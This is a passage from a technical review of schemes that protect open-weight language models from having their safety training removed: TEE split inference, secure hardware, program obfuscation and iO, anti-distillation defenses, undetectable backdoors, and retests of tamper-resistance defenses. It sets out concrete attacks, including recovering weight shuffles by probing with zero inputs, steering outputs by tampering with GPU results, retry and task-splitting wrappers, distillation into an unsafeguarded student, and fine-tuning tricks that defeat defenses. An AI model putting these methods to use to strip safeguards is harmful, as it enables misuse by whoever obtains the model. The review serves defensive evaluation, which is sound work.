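In TransLinkGuard, the TEE has to shuffle each activation to match the order of the next matrix W. It adds noise m first so that the user can't see the shuffle. The graphics processor's result then contains an extra term mW, which the TEE must subtract. If m is fresh every time, the TEE has to compute mW itself, which is the heavy multiplication that the graphics processor was supposed to handle. On Llama-3 8B with a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds with fresh noise.

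The fast alternative is to prepare K noise vectors nᵢ and their products nᵢW in advance and combine them with new random multipliers αᵢ:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

This cut the wait to 3.61 seconds, but the noise always stays within the same K dimensions, however random the multipliers are. With K = 10, an attacker can find those dimensions by sending the TEE an input of zeros about a dozen times, because only noise comes back. The attacker then filters those dimensions out and sends inputs with a single 1 in a known position to see where the 1 ends up. Repeating this for every position reveals the shuffle.

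Recovering the shuffle of one Llama-3 8B layer took 14,346 queries and about 6 minutes, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took 101 minutes. The reconstructed Llama model got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times as fast, because it no longer needed the TEE. Using more noise vectors only lengthened the attack in proportion, and 128 megabytes of secure memory would hold at most about 56 of them per layer. Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the protocol, not a commercial product.

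*MirageNet* (2026), a split design for image networks, also prepares in advance the terms that remove its noise. Whether the same attack would work on it depends on how often it reuses those terms.

### What carries over to safety removal

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all address whether someone can copy a private fine-tuned model whose base is public. An attacker who wants to remove safety training can use the public base to strip the obfuscation, but has less reason to, because they could simply train the base itself to answer harmful requests. The obfuscation would then protect only what the private fine-tuning had added.

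A developer's first release of a new model has no public base, and matching fails without one. When ArrowRevelio used a separately trained GPT-2 as its reference instead of the true base, it matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the recovered model did little better than chance. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that even the lighter disguises may be enough for a model trained from scratch. First releases are the best case for this approach, but the repeated-noise attack works on them too, and a single leak of the undisguised weights would give attackers a base for every later version.

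The published threat models also assume a better-behaved attacker than safety removal involves. Most of them describe a user who is curious but honest, meaning that the user reads everything on the graphics processor but runs the calculation correctly. Someone removing safeguards has no reason to do so. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed vector c to the result before returning it to the TEE. Under the general disguise above, the TEE then recovers

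xW + cΠ⁻¹D⁻¹

which is the correct output plus a fixed vector, in other words steering. The attacker would have to find a useful c without knowing D or Π, perhaps by trial and error on the model's answers, and none of these papers tried it on refusals. But it shows that the weights can stay secret while the user changes the model's behavior.

Soter and TSQP check the graphics processor's work by inserting test inputs whose correct results the TEE already knows. To save time, they build these tests from a small stored set of vectors, ten in Soter. Saini and colleagues used this to distinguish the tests from real data. An attacker can then return correct results for the tests and tamper with everything else. For safety removal, this result may matter more than recovering the weights.

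### Running the whole model in secure hardware

A developer doesn't need the disguise if the hardware also protects the graphics processor. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), NVIDIA's Confidential Computing has made this practical for AI, and several companies already sell services based on it. This protection is mainly available on recent server hardware, not on the laptops and phones where many people run open-weight models. For phones, *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting language models with TrustZone while balancing speed against TrustZone's limited memory.

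In such a release, the developer would publish an encrypted file. To run the model, the user's hardware would have to prove to the developer's server which program was running, a step called remote attestation. The server would send the key only to an approved program. The weights and activations would then be readable only inside the protected area, which would block fine-tuning, directional ablation and steering.

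Secure hardware could even stop users from prefilling the start of the model's answer, which no rearrangement of the weights can do. If the approved program assembles the prompt and writes the answer, it can reject an opening the user supplies and run a filter the user can't switch off. Cleverly worded requests would still work as often as they do on a hosted model with the same filters.

The weak point is that the attacker owns the machine. Most confidential AI services protect a customer's data from the company that runs the computers, but still depend on that company to keep intruders away from the hardware. According to the survey, a TEE is not designed to withstand a physical attacker. The TEE.Fail attack read signals from the memory connections of such systems, exploiting encryption that turns identical data into identical ciphertext. When a developer ships an encrypted model to the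 public, no trusted provider guards the hardware, and anyone running the model can open the machine.

A model released this way is closer to a hosted service run in the customer's building than to an open release in the usual sense. Users could keep their data on their own machines, but they couldn't inspect the model, adapt it or run it on unapproved hardware, and the developer could stop issuing keys.

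## What do the impossibility theorems for obfuscation rule out?

The impossibility theorems rule out a tool that can rewrite every program so that people can run it but learn nothing beyond its outputs. They leave open whether some tool could do this for a particular language model. Even a perfect tool would not prevent safety removal, because obfuscation doesn't change the output a program gives for each input, and jailbreaks show that some inputs get harmful answers from today's models.

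Program obfuscation aims to hide how a program produces its answers, even from an attacker who has the whole program and runs it on their own machine. It relies on mathematics rather than on secure hardware such as a sealed chip. The impossibility theorems concern programs in general, so they are as relevant to model theft as to safety removal.

### The virtual black box

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first presented in 2001, defined the ideal. An obfuscator O takes a program C and produces a new program O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. It must also act as a virtual black box, meaning that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from O(C), they could also compute by submitting inputs to C and reading the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient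 simulator S with

|P(A(O(C)) = 1) − P(Sᶜ = 1)| ≤ ε

Here Sᶜ means that S can query C but has no access to C's code, and ε must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the size of C.

In this definition, A produces only a yes-or-no answer. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because it makes an impossibility result stronger. If A could output anything, no obfuscator could meet the definition for a function that is hard to learn from queries, because A could output O(C), a working program, and someone limited to queries couldn't produce one.

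Virtual black-box obfuscation would stop a model's weights, activations and gradients from revealing any yes-or-no fact that queries couldn't reveal. But an attacker trying to remove the model's safeguards wants a program, and it would not stop them from using the obfuscated model as part of another program.

### A program that betrays itself

The proof uses two small programs. Choose two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long. The program C gives β if its input is α, and zero otherwise:

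C(x) = β if x = α, and 0 otherwise

The program D takes another program P as its input and tests whether P knows the secret:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

Someone who has code for both programs can run D on C and get 1. Obfuscation, however thorough, can't prevent this, because the obfuscated code still computes the same function.

Someone who can only send queries will almost always get zeros, because C returns zero unless they guess α, and D returns zero unless they submit a program that turns α into β. If k is 128, each query has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of succeeding, so even a billion billion queries would almost certainly fail. This person almost certainly can't tell C from a program Z that always returns zero. Someone with the code can easily tell them apart by running D on each, because D(C) is 1 and D(Z) is 0 unless β is all zeros. Someone with the code can therefore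 answer a yes-or-no question that someone limited to queries can't, which the definition forbids.

The definition concerns one program, so Barak and colleagues join the pair with a switch:

F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x)

An attacker who receives O(F) sets the switch to 0 to get a program for C and to 1 to get a program for D, then runs D on C as before.

The remaining difficulty is that a circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates, accepts inputs of only one length, and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues solved this by giving D three new functions. It outputs the bits of α in encrypted form, performs logic operations on encrypted bits, and outputs α when given an encrypted β. An attacker with the code of C can use D to run that code gate by gate on the encrypted α, obtain the encrypted β and exchange it for α, without ever fitting the code into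 D. An attacker without the code has the encrypted bits but doesn't know which operations to perform on them.

This version needs encryption, which requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Barak and colleagues show that such functions would exist if an efficient obfuscator did, so the impossibility of efficient obfuscators doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

For some specially built programs, an attacker can recover the entire original source code from any program with the same function, in time roughly proportional to the square of that program's running time. An attacker who can only query the program cannot learn even one particular bit of the code.

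### What the proof covers

No obfuscator can meet the definition for every program, even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or the obfuscated program may make an occasional mistake on any input. Under common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, the same is true for shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, which makes it a simple artificial neuron. Under those assumptions, then, an obfuscator meant only for shallow neural networks couldn't meet the definition for all of them either.

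The impossibility theorems don't establish whether a particular language model can be obfuscated. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", since they designed it to output a secret when given its own code. A language model can take code as input, but an obfuscated copy of the model would be far too long to fit, and the model has no built-in test for recognizing that copy.

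Some programs are easy to obfuscate. If anyone can learn a function exactly from queries, the developer can publish the learned program, which reveals nothing that queries would not. Under certain assumptions, cryptographers can also obfuscate a program that accepts one secret password and rejects everything else. Researchers don't yet know where language models fall between the password checker and the counterexample.

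### When the attacker already knows something

In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai proved that many natural classes of functions, not just contrived programs, cannot be obfuscated if the attacker has some extra information besides the obfuscated program. That assumption is realistic for nearly every use of obfuscation. The result holds even when the extra information is unrelated to the particular function the developer chose.

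Roughly speaking, the extra information can replace D by serving as a disguised tester that reveals a secret to anyone who supplies working code for the function, so the function itself no longer needs to be contrived. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extended the result to every family of functions whose outputs look sufficiently random, including all encryption algorithms, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind described below, is possible.

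Attackers of open-weight models do have extra information, and a public base model was enough to undo most of the disguises in the previous sections. But the theorems rely on a very special kind of extra information, which *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation* calls contrived, so they don't show that a public base model would help against a real obfuscator.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

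Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) provides a weaker guarantee. If two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁).

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a very slow method that satisfies this definition. The obfuscator goes through all programs of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of the same size therefore yield the same output. For a program only 100 bits long, the search could involve 2¹⁰⁰ candidates.

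The definition doesn't mention hiding anything in particular, so it's hard to see at first what it is good for. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, supplied an answer. They call an obfuscator best-possible if its output leaks no more than any other program with the same size and function, and for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to iO. The argument from iO to best-possible is short:

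1. Suppose an attacker can learn some fact from iO(C), and let C′ be any program with the same size and function as C.
2. The attacker must learn the same fact from iO(C′), or else the difference would let them tell the two apart.
3. Anyone who has C′ can run the obfuscator on it and then carry out the same attack, so C′ already leaked the fact.

A developer can also add useless instructions to C before obfuscating it, so that the comparison includes larger programs, some of which may leak less.

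Best-possible obfuscation works in some cases where a virtual black box is impossible. But Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that if it were secure against unlimited computing power, the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse. Most experts consider that very unlikely, so a practical scheme has to rely on certain problems being too hard for real attackers to solve.

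iO would perfectly hide the secret order of a shuffled model's hidden units, provided the developer fixed the arithmetic so that every copy rounded the same way. The 14,336! versions of a Llama layer would all look alike after obfuscation, but hiding the order wouldn't by itself protect the safeguards.

### Building it from older assumptions

For years, every proposed iO scheme relied on an assumption made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons.

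| Assumption | What has to be hard |
|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Telling a system of linear equations with a small error in each one from random numbers |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields | The same, when most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong |
| A simple pseudorandom generator | Telling its output from random bits, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits |
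| SXDH | Telling a certain combination of two secret exponents from a random value, in two linked algebraic groups |

All four problems must resist attacks that run for somewhat less than exponential time. ArrowCloak's security claim also invoked LWE, but without a valid proof. This scheme has a proof that anyone who breaks it must break at least one of the four assumptions.

Earlier work had reduced iO to three of these assumptions plus one missing part, a special pseudorandom generator. Its seed, the short random input that it expands, has a public part and a private part. The output must look random to someone who sees the public part, and the calculation may multiply at most two private numbers together at a time. Jain, Lin and Sahai used LPN to build it, starting from an ordinary generator G and its secret input σ:

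b = sA + e + σ

The vector b and the random table A are public, while s and the errors e stay private. Under LPN, b looks random and so hides σ. Since e is mostly zero, b − sA equals σ in nearly every entry, and the generator G can use it in place of σ. Each output bit of G depends on only a few bits of σ, so with this substitution it is a polynomial of limited degree in the entries of s.

That degree may still be too high. The solution is to multiply some of the entries in advance and include the results in the private seed. For example,

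s₁s₂s₃s₄ = (s₁s₂) · (s₃s₄)

turns a product of four private numbers into a product of two. Because s is much shorter than σ, the list of products stays short enough. The seed also contains compact corrections for the few outputs that the errors in e would spoil.

The special generator makes a suitable form of functional encryption possible. In functional encryption, a key tied to a function F lets its holder learn F(x) from an encrypted x, but nothing else about x. The standard way to build iO from this starts with the developer publishing an encryption of the program together with an empty input. A key turns this into two new encryptions, one with a 0 added to the input and one with a 1, and the user keeps the one that matches the next bit of their own input. The user repeats this step for each bit. The program stays encrypted throughout, and after the last bit a final key reveals only its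 output.

A large quantum computer would break the SXDH assumption. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), it is still unknown whether indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can be secure against such a computer. All current candidates based on lattices, the usual foundation for quantum-resistant encryption, rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

### What it costs in 2026

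An obfuscation scheme can exist and still be too slow to use. *Obfuscation* (2026), a plain-language overview on Vitalik Buterin's blog, reviewed by Aayush Jain, puts the running time of the more rigorous schemes above λ¹⁰. The security parameter λ is usually 100 or 120, so this is a factor of at least 10²⁰. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations to produce one token. If obfuscation multiplied that number by 10²⁰, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 50 million years per token.

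Newer constructions are reducing this enormous amount of computation. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced the step that repeats encryption for every input bit with simple matrix products, which they estimate makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast. But the remaining decryption still takes most of the computation, and in the June 2026 revision they still describe iO as "far from practical". The scheme also relies on new lattice assumptions, and its proof of general iO holds in an idealized model.

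PSE's *Machina iO*, an implementation project from the Ethereum community, has a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits, and its roadmap shows 10% completion. A token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so a 64-bit input can hold three.

Elsewhere, the overhead of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is too large even for modest uses. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed a signature scheme whose security depends on iO, but implemented it without the obfuscation. The overhead was too large for them even though, in the best published obfuscation scheme, the size of the obfuscated program grows only slightly faster than the size of the original.

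Work on the underlying assumptions continues too. In October 2026, Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, found a better attack on a relative of LPN that some later iO constructions use. Each equation in this problem adds up k of n secret bits and records whether the sum is odd or even, and a few of the recorded results are wrong. The attacker has to tell such a system from random bits. If there are n^β equations and a fraction n^(−δ) of them are wrong, with δ between 0 and 1, the previous method worked when

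β > δ + k(1 − δ)

and the new one replaces k with k − 1. With k = 3, δ = 0.8 and 1,000 secret bits, the number of equations an attacker needs falls from about 16,000 to 4,000, ignoring constant factors.

This narrows the settings that designers can safely choose, but it doesn't break iO. The 2020 construction uses a version of LPN over large fields in which each equation involves many unknowns, and Bangachev doesn't attack that version.

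### What iO would hide in a language model

If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) took little enough compute to use on a language model, an attacker who received the obfuscated model could learn no more from it than from any other program of the same size that gives the same answers. If one of those programs lacks the harmful ability, the obfuscated model would hide that ability.

Suppose a chat program works out the answer to a dangerous question, then discards it and prints a refusal. If the weights aren't obfuscated, an attacker can read the answer before the program discards it. Suppose a second program, padded to the same size, prints the same refusal but never contained the answer. After obfuscation, nobody can tell which program they have, so nobody can extract the answer. The developer doesn't need to know how to write the second program, because the proof requires only that it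 exists.

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) could be useful for unlearning. If no prompt brought out the suppressed knowledge, and a program of the same size could give the same answers without containing that knowledge, iO would keep attackers from recovering it by relearning.

The prefilling results show that current chat models don't meet the condition. The harmful answers they give after an agreeable opening are part of their function, so any program with the same function must give them too.

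A developer could obfuscate a larger program that contains the model. Like the approved program in secure hardware, this program would write and filter the whole answer itself, so users couldn't choose the opening words. It would also have to compute its random choices from the request with a secret key, so that users couldn't control those either. Barak and colleagues used the same technique in their proof.

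The filter would then have to work on every request. With 128,000 possible tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² different requests of 20 tokens. If even one of them produces the dangerous answer, the program does not compute the same function as the harmless one, and the iO guarantee does not apply to the pair.

An attacker can make unlimited attempts to find that request. *Obfuscation* points out that an obfuscated program can't prevent people from copying it, so it can't keep a reliable record of the past. A user who has made too many attempts can start again from a fresh copy.

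### Building around the box

An attacker can also write new code around the obfuscated program. The simplest wrapper rewords a request and tries again after every refusal. If each rewording independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A more elaborate wrapper could use a weaker model without safeguards to split a dangerous task into questions that look harmless, send them to the obfuscated model and combine the answers. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated model is answering each question as the developer intended.

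Distillation removes the need for the original program. The attacker collects the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) distinguishes training the student on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token from training it only on the teacher's text.

A teacher model's token probabilities are much more informative than text sampled from it. If the teacher gives some token a 20% chance, anyone who can read the probabilities sees this at once. Estimating it to within about 2 percentage points from sampled text takes roughly 400 samples. A developer who obfuscates a program that returns only text can therefore make distillation harder, but not prevent it.

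The student doesn't have to inherit the teacher's refusals, because an attacker can start with an open model that has no safeguards and train it on the teacher's answers to ordinary questions in chemistry or programming. *Imprinting* (2026) examines how much of the teacher's attitude toward harm the student would still pick up. The study prepared three versions of a teacher: the base version, one that accepts harm and one that avoids it. It then collected their answers to science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364, and kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly.

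Each student was trained on one teacher's correct answers, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Distillation "can shift student behavior", according to the paper's subtitle. This could hinder an attacker if a cautious teacher makes the student more cautious, but the attacker can train the student further afterwards.

### Making answers hard to learn from

Defenses against distillation are meant to give users good answers that make poor training data. Their designers want to stop competitors from copying hosted models, and they don't test the defenses against safety removal.

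Antidistillation sampling changes how the teacher chooses its words. It uses a small stand-in for the student, with weights φ, and computes the gradient g of that model's loss on a useful task. For each possible next token t, it then estimates how much learning t would harm the student:

harm(t) ≈ [log P(t; φ + εg) − log P(t; φ − εg)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small number, and P(t; φ) is the probability the stand-in assigns to t. A positive result means that learning t moves the student in a direction that increases its loss, so the teacher picks such tokens more often. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that, at equal teacher accuracy, this hurts students considerably more than making the teacher's choices more random.

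The defense also makes the teacher less useful to honest users. The evaluation counted the defense as practical as long as the teacher's accuracy fell by no more than 20 percentage points, and the teacher's answers often contained strange fragments. Each token requires two extra runs of the stand-in model.

*DOGe* (2025) trains the teacher itself to write misleadingly. In its successful example, a 7-billion-parameter model solves a math problem coherently but adds expressions of doubt and needless checks, which make the reasoning hard to imitate. In a rare failure, the reasoning becomes a meaningless mixture of languages, though the final answer is still right.

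*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher model's weights unchanged and trains a small added component to alter the teacher's output probabilities where imitation is most sensitive to changes. The paper reports that imitation was much less successful, while the teacher's accuracy and fluency stayed close to the original.

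The two kinds of protection would complement each other, because obfuscation would stop an attacker from deleting the added part or using normal sampling, as they could in an ordinary open release. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) acknowledges that the teacher's owner can change only the teacher's output, not the student's design, its training or the questions. Even with obfuscation, an attacker could therefore discard the reasoning and keep the final answers, or have another model rewrite the text before training the student on it.

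### Secrets that survive inspection

Obfuscating a whole model may be impractical, but it is sometimes possible to hide a smaller secret in ordinary weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed this for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets whoever planted it change the model's answer.

One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model, but hides it only from people who can do no more than send queries. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer that the key holder wants. Nobody else can find such an input, so queries won't reveal the backdoor. Anyone who reads the program can see the check and delete it.

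Another construction stays hidden from someone who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to models that learn from random features, meaning the first layer consists of random numbers and training changes only what comes after it. The trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the replacements from ordinary random numbers. Someone who knows the pattern can change the model's answer by slightly adjusting the input.

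A secret can therefore stay hidden in weights even from a white-box attacker. The proof covers a simple kind of classifier, though, whereas training a large language model changes all its layers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also argues that backdoors planted through manipulated training data lack this kind of protection.

Hiding a safeguard in the weights in the same way would not make it durable, even if an attacker could never locate it. A 2025 paper that Goldwasser worked on, subtitled "Backdoor removal without detection", is about removing hidden backdoors without finding them first. People who fine-tune away a model's refusals don't need to find the safeguard either, because training changes whichever weights produce the refusals.

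## How should a scheme be tested, and what does it cost honest users?

A fair test lets attackers study the scheme and undo whatever is easy to undo before they start removing the safeguards. *TamperBench*, a broad suite of tampering attacks, doesn't yet include such attackers. Even a scheme that passes a fair test may hinder honest users too much, because many of them also need to read, retrain or combine weights.

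### The precedent of obfuscated gradients

An attack that follows gradients can fail because the defense works or because the gradients are bad. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that researchers easily confuse the two. They studied defenses against adversarial examples, not model theft or safety removal. They call gradients obfuscated when a defense's design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. The table lists the three forms they found, each with its closest parallel among the schemes for protecting weights.

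| Form | What spoils the gradient | How the attacker gets around it | Closest parallel in protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Computes the gradient as if the step were smooth | The rule that sets gradients to zero in the Unidirectional Safety Gate |
| Stochastic | Random changes that alter the gradient on every run | Averages the gradient over many runs | A server that switches between models |
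| Exploding or vanishing | A long chain of calculations that makes gradients huge or tiny | Changes variables so that the gradients become moderate | SpecDef's stretched matrices |

For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker gets no useful gradient. But rounding moves each value by at most 0.05, so the attacker can run the classifier with rounding and compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. This approximation is usually accurate enough to guide the search.

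Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers who could read the weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks adapted to those seven broke six completely and one partly, and left five of the classifiers right at most 5% of the time. The most successful of the nine defenses trained its classifier on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under attack was 47% on small photographs, and the new attacks didn't contradict its designers' claims.

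SpecDef repeats the pattern in the table's last row. It makes gradients explode but doesn't remove the harmful solutions an attacker wants. The attacker can use a change of variables that splits each stretched matrix into several moderate ones.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, which testers can adapt to fine-tuning. Gradients are probably obfuscated if attacks that don't use them do better than attacks that do, if random search finds what gradient attacks miss, or if single-step attacks beat multi-step ones. The same is true if raising the limit on an attack doesn't help the attacker, or if removing the limit doesn't guarantee success. An unlimited attacker could retrain every weight of an open-weight model from scratch, so a test in which unlimited training fails is probably flawed. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation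 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs don't catch every case.

### Retests of fine-tuning defenses

Defenses against malicious fine-tuning have had similar problems. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise. The researchers tested it with its designers' own model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples.

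When the attack was run five times at each learning rate, the most successful run at two of the rates made the protected model almost as harmful as the same attack made the unprotected one. The originally reported result fell within the range of the five runs, so it was genuine, but an attacker could get a more harmful model by rerunning the attack. TAR also failed under some random seeds. Other small changes, such as using another implementation of the same training method or a slightly different prompt format, also made large differences.

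A defense that usually works therefore gives little protection against someone who can repeat the attack. If each run has a 30% chance of success, five independent runs succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defenses and tested six of them on four models by fine-tuning for longer, with three passes over harmful data. All 72 runs on protected models left the model more harmful than at release. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, protected models became almost as harmful as the unprotected one. But one defense kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

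An earlier version of the paper, titled *One Step to the Side*, tested an attack that avoids this damage. Several defenses try to make harmful training ruin the model, and they assume that the attacker minimizes only the loss on harmful examples, L_harm. An attacker can add the loss on ordinary tasks:

L = L_harm + λ · L_useful

The number λ sets how much weight useful abilities get. With λ = 1, a step that lowers the harmful loss by 1 but raises the useful loss by 3 increases the total by 2, so training avoids it even if the attacker doesn't know how the trap works.

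This attack raised the share of harmful answers by 20 to 74 percentage points across the same six defenses. Average scores on four tests of general ability changed by between −1.8 and +6.5 points for five of the defenses. For the sixth, they rose by 26 points, apparently because the attack also repaired damage the defense had done. The attack was less reliable against one defense on Qwen3-8B, where harmful answers rose by an average of 24 points but the three runs varied by more than that.

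Zloczower and colleagues also tried training on only harmful data, with a learning-rate schedule that begins with very large steps to move the model out of the protected region, then quickly switches to normal ones. Against a self-degrading defense called SDD, this attack raised the share of harmful answers by 64 to 71 points and lowered average ability by 1 to 8 points.

### What TamperBench measures

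*TamperBench* makes such tests easier to compare by running the same attacks on every model. Its 21 main models have up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them are protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of its nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. Two use harmless data to imitate accidental damage, two use harmful data in English, one uses harmful data in French, and three teach the model to comply when a prompt contains a particular jailbreak. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes the numbers that represent the prompt.

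The benchmark scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. It measures general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings such as learning rate and number of steps, then picks the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, attacks can badly damage a model's abilities. One reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%, which would leave an attacker with a model that complies but is much less capable.

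For every model, at least one attack reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. In 14 of the 21 cases, the most harmful attack trained the model to comply with requests framed as educational. In a smaller test, harmful fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so size gave no protection.

TAR did best among the five protected versions, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, though TAR still scored only 24% under a judge that ignored format.

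Defenses did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With tuned settings, a defense called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still brought harmfulness to at least 0.82 on every model protected by Booster or a variant of TAR. These defenses may therefore help a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, even though they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

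None of the nine attacks first undoes a rescaling, merges added layers or aligns the weights with another copy, and none uses directional ablation or plain prefilling. The fine-tuning attacks all use one optimizer, AdamW. In a side test on one model, adding two other optimizers to the search didn't produce a stronger attack, but that model had ordinary weights.

A model treated with SpecDef would therefore probably score very well on resistance, even though an attacker could easily restore the original weights. With a large enough scaling factor, most fine-tuning runs would collapse, and the benchmark would discard them for losing too much ability. The prompt attack would work as before, but it was one of the milder attacks on larger models.

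### A procedure for disguised weights

To fill these gaps, the procedure below combines the retests with the attacks on disguised weights. It is a proposal, and no single source describes all of it.

Developers should begin with a limited claim that testers can check, because nobody can check every possible attack on a "tamper-proof" model. Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could claim that removing the safeguards would cost a professional team at least $10,000, even if the team has the public base model.

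The test needs two controls: an unprotected copy of the model and a copy with only its hidden units shuffled. Shuffling cannot slow ordinary fine-tuning, so the test is flawed if the shuffled copy appears more resistant than the unprotected one by a margin larger than the usual variation between runs.

Before the attack, testers should normalize the known symmetries, which means putting the weights into a standard form. They can merge neighboring layers that have no other function between them, fold in the normalization scales and balance the queries and keys of each attention head. If ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K‖ are the overall sizes of the two matrices, the balancing factor is

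c = √(‖W_K‖ / ‖W_Q‖)

and the tester replaces W_Q with cW_Q and W_K with W_K/c. If the sizes are 80 and 1.25, then c is 0.125 and both become 10. Without this balancing, the number of training steps may only reflect how the developer scaled the weights. The balanced form isn't always the fastest to attack, so testers should also try several other scales and report the fastest.

Testers should then sweep learning rates, schedules, optimizers and random seeds, because defenses often fail only at some settings. SpecDef, for instance, made one attack faster when its scaling factor was too small. Testers should report the successful attack that takes the fewest resources, because an attacker would use that one. At least some runs should include the loss on useful tasks, and every result should come with a measure of general ability, so that a ruined model doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

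Tests should include some attacks that don't use gradients. Directional ablation and a fixed prefill have worked against TAR and SEAM to varying degrees. If such attacks beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, the scheme may be spoiling gradients without protecting the safeguards.

Attackers in the test should also get several copies of the protected model and the public base. Anyone can collect these after a public release, and they are enough to undo most secret shuffles and scale factors. If the model is the developer's first and has no public base, attackers in a separate test should get undisguised weights from an earlier training stage, to show how much protection would remain if such weights leaked.

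Preprocessing belongs in the attacker's cost, and so do failed attempts. If preparation takes t₀ hours and each of n runs takes t hours on hardware that costs p per hour, the total is

cost = p · (t₀ + n · t) + data + labor

Suppose a defense raises the number of steps an attack needs from 50 to 5,000, each step takes one second and the hardware costs $3 an hour. The attack then takes 100 times as long, but a successful run costs only $4.17, up from about 4 cents. A 40-run search would cost $167. If the attacker can restore the original weights in two minutes, that adds 10 cents once, and each run again costs about 4 cents. Reporting money and hours as well as steps shows how little the attack costs. Casper and colleagues note that researchers also measure attacks in tokens, computing power and effort, which makes results hard to compare.

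Finally, another team should attack the scheme. A claim of security holds only if every attack fails, and designers naturally test the attacks they thought of. Some do try to anticipate informed attackers. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests its defense, PATCHER, against four kinds of adaptive attack, including changed training settings and changed losses. That is better than testing against a single fixed attack, but the scheme still needs an outside team that has a reason to find new ones.

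### What honest users lose

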